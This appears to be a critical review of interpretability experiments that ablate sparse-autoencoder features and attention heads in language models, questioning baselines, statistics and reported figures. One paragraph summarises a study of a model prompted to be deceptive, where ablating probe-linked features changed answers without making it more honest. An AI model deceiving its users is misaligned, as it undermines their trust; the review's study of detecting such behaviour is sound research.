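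The ten most selective features all had an AUC of 1.00 as detectors of their names. Because the negative examples did not contain the name, a feature that was active whenever the name appeared, in either role, would also have scored 1.00. The difference in mean activation between the two roles is better evidence that the features represent the indirect object.

Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67, or 18% of its normal value, on prompts where the feature's name was the answer. Other prompts were almost unaffected, which Munigety takes as evidence that the effect is specific to the name. But the feature was barely active on those prompts, so ablating it there removed almost nothing.

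### What ablating fifteen features tests

Ablating the 15 most selective features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33 and left 98.4% of answers correct. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, because the model has redundant ways of doing the task.

Ablating 15 features sounds like a severe test, but the top ten belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one correct name. The joint ablation therefore removes mainly one relevant feature from any given prompt. If each of the ten costs 0.65 on its own name, and each name is correct in one prompt in 16, ablating all ten should lower the average by

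10/16 × 0.65 = 0.41.

The observed fall for ten features was 0.39. Redundancy is not needed to explain the result, because a loss of about 0.7 from a lead of 3.7 will rarely change the answer.

A test of redundancy would use only prompts whose answer is "Mary". It would ablate every SAE feature that promotes "Mary", first separately and then together, to see whether the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses. This may well happen. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it, and notes that other features may carry the same concept, so it steered each feature in both directions instead. Self-repair in later layers could also hide part of the loss.

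Munigety also found that the 15 name features explained 31% of the activation's variance, while the 20 most active features on each prompt explained 95%. Ablating a few of the most active features would have shown whether selectivity is better than activation strength at finding features that affect the model's output.

### Selectivity and effect in ten features

Munigety reports that the more selective features had smaller effects. Selectivity here is the feature's mean activation when its name is the indirect object, divided by its mean activation when the name is the subject.

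| Name | Selectivity ratio | Loss of logit difference when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation is −0.56, which is not significant at the 5% level. With ten features it would have to be beyond ±0.63, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.10. The negative value also depends on the first three rows, since the correlation among the other seven features is +0.49.

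The paper says that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but its table contradicts this. Dan's feature is the least selective and has an effect of 0.41, which is smaller than the 0.52 for Adam's feature.

The ratio is also a poor measure when the denominator is close to zero. A feature with mean activations of 40 and 4 has a ratio of 10, and one with 40 and 0.125 has a ratio of 320, although the gap between the two roles is nearly the same. Munigety also selected these ten from 1,024 features for their selectivity, so even a strong correlation among them would be weak evidence that selective features have larger effects than unselective ones. The data do show that the most selective feature on a shortlist does not always have the largest effect.

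### Active on new prompts, but with less effect

Munigety tested whether the findings depended on the wording by replacing the places and objects and, separately, changing the sentence to the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to".

| | Original prompts | New places and objects | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference without edits | 3.73 | 3.47 | 3.22 |
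| Recovery from head 9.9 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Recovery from head 9.6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Recovery from head 10.7 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.54 |
| Average loss from ablating a name's SAE feature | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The results for the heads barely changed. This agrees with *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object. The heads kept their functions on those prompts, and the circuit changed mainly by gaining some input connections.

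The SAE features also stayed active on the reworded prompts, with mean activations of 27 to 44 compared with 28 to 52 before, and their AUC remained 1.00. But ablating them had less than half the effect it had on the original prompts. The loss fell from 0.85 to 0.08 for Sid's feature but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary's. Munigety concludes that a feature can be a robust detector without being a robust cause.

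Part of the fall has a simpler explanation. The features were 10% to 20% less active, so ablating them removed less, and the logit difference was already 14% lower before ablation. Reductions of 20% and 14% would together lower 0.89 to about 0.61, which doesn't account for the whole fall.

However, 0.89 may not be the right starting point. Elsewhere the paper gives the average loss on original prompts as 0.67, and the ten features in its table average 0.65. The table lists 0.34 for Sid's feature instead of 0.85. Starting from 0.65, the same two reductions would give about 0.45, close to the observed 0.42. To support the claim that activity and effect diverge, the researcher would therefore need to repeat the experiment and measure both kinds of prompt in the same way.

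The model answered correctly for all eight names absent from the SAE's training data, but none of the ten selected features was the most active for any of them. One other feature was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, and the remaining four names were split between two more. The finding that each name has its own feature therefore depends partly on which names the training data included.

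Munigety also estimates, using assumed prices and an assumed error rate, that using the features as monitors would cut the cost of name errors in a customer-service system by 99%. More importantly, the estimate is not evidence that the features can catch a wrong answer, because the detection tests distinguished prompts that contained a name from prompts that did not, and GPT-2 small made almost no mistakes on this task.

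### Choosing random units for comparison

Munigety did not ablate random SAE features for comparison, so a loss of 0.67 might be typical of any feature that is equally active at the final token. Other studies have made this comparison in several ways, and the choice of method can change the conclusion.

Random units should come from the same layers as the candidates. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) selected attention heads by their attention patterns and compared them with ten random sets from the same layers. In one Pythia experiment, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Ablating the random sets lowered it by 21 points on average, but individual results ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so a single random set could have made the selected heads look either crucial or harmless. Many of the selected heads were in the first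 layer, where removing almost anything can damage the whole computation.

The random units should also be about as active as the candidates. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment, used 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. Because its selection method favours neurons with particular activation statistics, the researchers drew 20 more sets that matched the candidates' activation frequency and mean. They also point out that in a task with two answers, any set of neurons that shifts the decision will seem specific to one answer.

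Another approach is to compare edits of similar size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired each SAE feature that represented a single token with five controls of similar magnitude, and ablated them at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features damaged the token's logit, whereas ablating the controls had almost no effect. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also ablated the neurons with the largest weights, to check whether its "keystone" neurons mattered only because their weights were large.

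The number of random sets limits the strength of the evidence. If removing the candidates does more damage than removing any one of 20 random sets, the probability of that result by luck is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With ten sets it is 9%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,000. It selected the five heads with the largest effects in one half of the data and tested them on the other half, where removing them did far more damage than removing random heads (p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 sets can give).

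Huang also found that a small error in the intervention can invalidate the results. The ablation has to remove a head's output before the attention block's output projection, which mixes the heads. A naive ablation that did not do this produced scores almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (correlation 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

A random set of units can be too weak a baseline, so it helps to also compare against units that a rival method would have chosen. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a model prompted to be deceptive. Ablating SAE features chosen only for their alignment with a probe shifted the probe's reading by 0.24. Ablating a different set shifted it by 0.05 but had more influence on the model's answers. Ablating 16 features from this second set changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True".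 Accuracy did not improve, so ablating the features changed the model's answers without making it more honest.

Researchers can also specify where an effect should be absent. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) looked for SAE features that detect ungrammatical sentences. To pass, a set of features had to have a larger effect than random features on ungrammatical sentences, but an effect not significantly different from theirs on grammatical ones. The set also had to meet all the criteria in the same layer.

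### Features shared by an answer and its chain of thought

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar combination to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers, who are not the team that developed RACE, asked whether a model relies on the same SAE features when it answers directly as when it reasons first.

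They ran five models on four question sets, once with a chain of thought and once without, and kept the questions on which both answers agreed. At the answer token, they recorded which SAE features were active in each run. Let S be the set of features active in both. They measured how similar the two runs were, then subtracted the features in S from the direct run and recorded

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with S ablated).

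The similarity of the runs barely predicted the effect. Questions with above-median similarity had an above-median Δp in 54% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two runs can share many features that have little influence on the answer.

The ablation had a large effect. The table gives the average Δp on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, along with three comparisons. The random features were active in the direct run but not shared. The researchers tried to match the number of features in S in one comparison and the size of the edit in another.

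| Model | Shared features | Random, same number | Random, same size of edit | Most active features, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.795 | 0.189 | 0.066 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.924 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.935 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.479 | 0.088 | 0.076 | 0.494 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.810 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.819 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of random features as close to zero, but in Llama they were about half as large as those of the shared features. The comparison for Llama was also unequal, because an average question had 13.5 shared features but only 5.2 that were active in the direct run alone, so a random set could not be as large as S. The study's best evidence that the shared features matter more than others comes from the two Qwen models, where the groups were about the same size and the shared features still had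 four to five times the effect.

Choosing the most active features worked about as well as choosing the features shared by both runs. The researchers count this in favour of the shared features, which they did not select for how strongly they activate. But strongly active features may be more likely to appear in both runs, in which case the two methods would select many of the same features. Reporting the overlap between the two sets would show whether they do.

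One of the study's checks suggests that small values of Δp are unreliable. Ablating features that were active only in the chain-of-thought run should not change the direct run, since their activation there is zero, but the reported average Δp values range from 0.008 to 0.096. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama's Δp for the shared features was 0.037, which is within that range.

Some of the shared features were also generic. When the researchers left out those shared on more than 90% of questions, the full effect remained in the Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained in Llama on a set of logic questions.

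The researchers also replaced the whole activation with only the contribution of the shared features. This fully restored the answer's probability on average, while random sets of the same size restored 45%. But in Llama, random sets restored over 90%. The researchers drew these sets from all the features active in the direct run. About 70% of those features were shared, so the random sets also consisted mostly of shared features.

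These results are harder to interpret as evidence about the chain of thought. Both runs end in the same answer, so features that promote that answer should be active in both, even if the written reasoning had no influence. To exclude such features, Wang and colleagues ran the model on each answer letter alone, noted which SAE features were active, and left these out of the ablation. The effect was almost unchanged. But this check finds features that respond to reading "B", and different features may make the model write "B". Output scores would be a better way to find the features that affect writing. The researchers could also patch in the shared features from a chain of thought that leads to a different answer, and see whether the direct answer changes to match.
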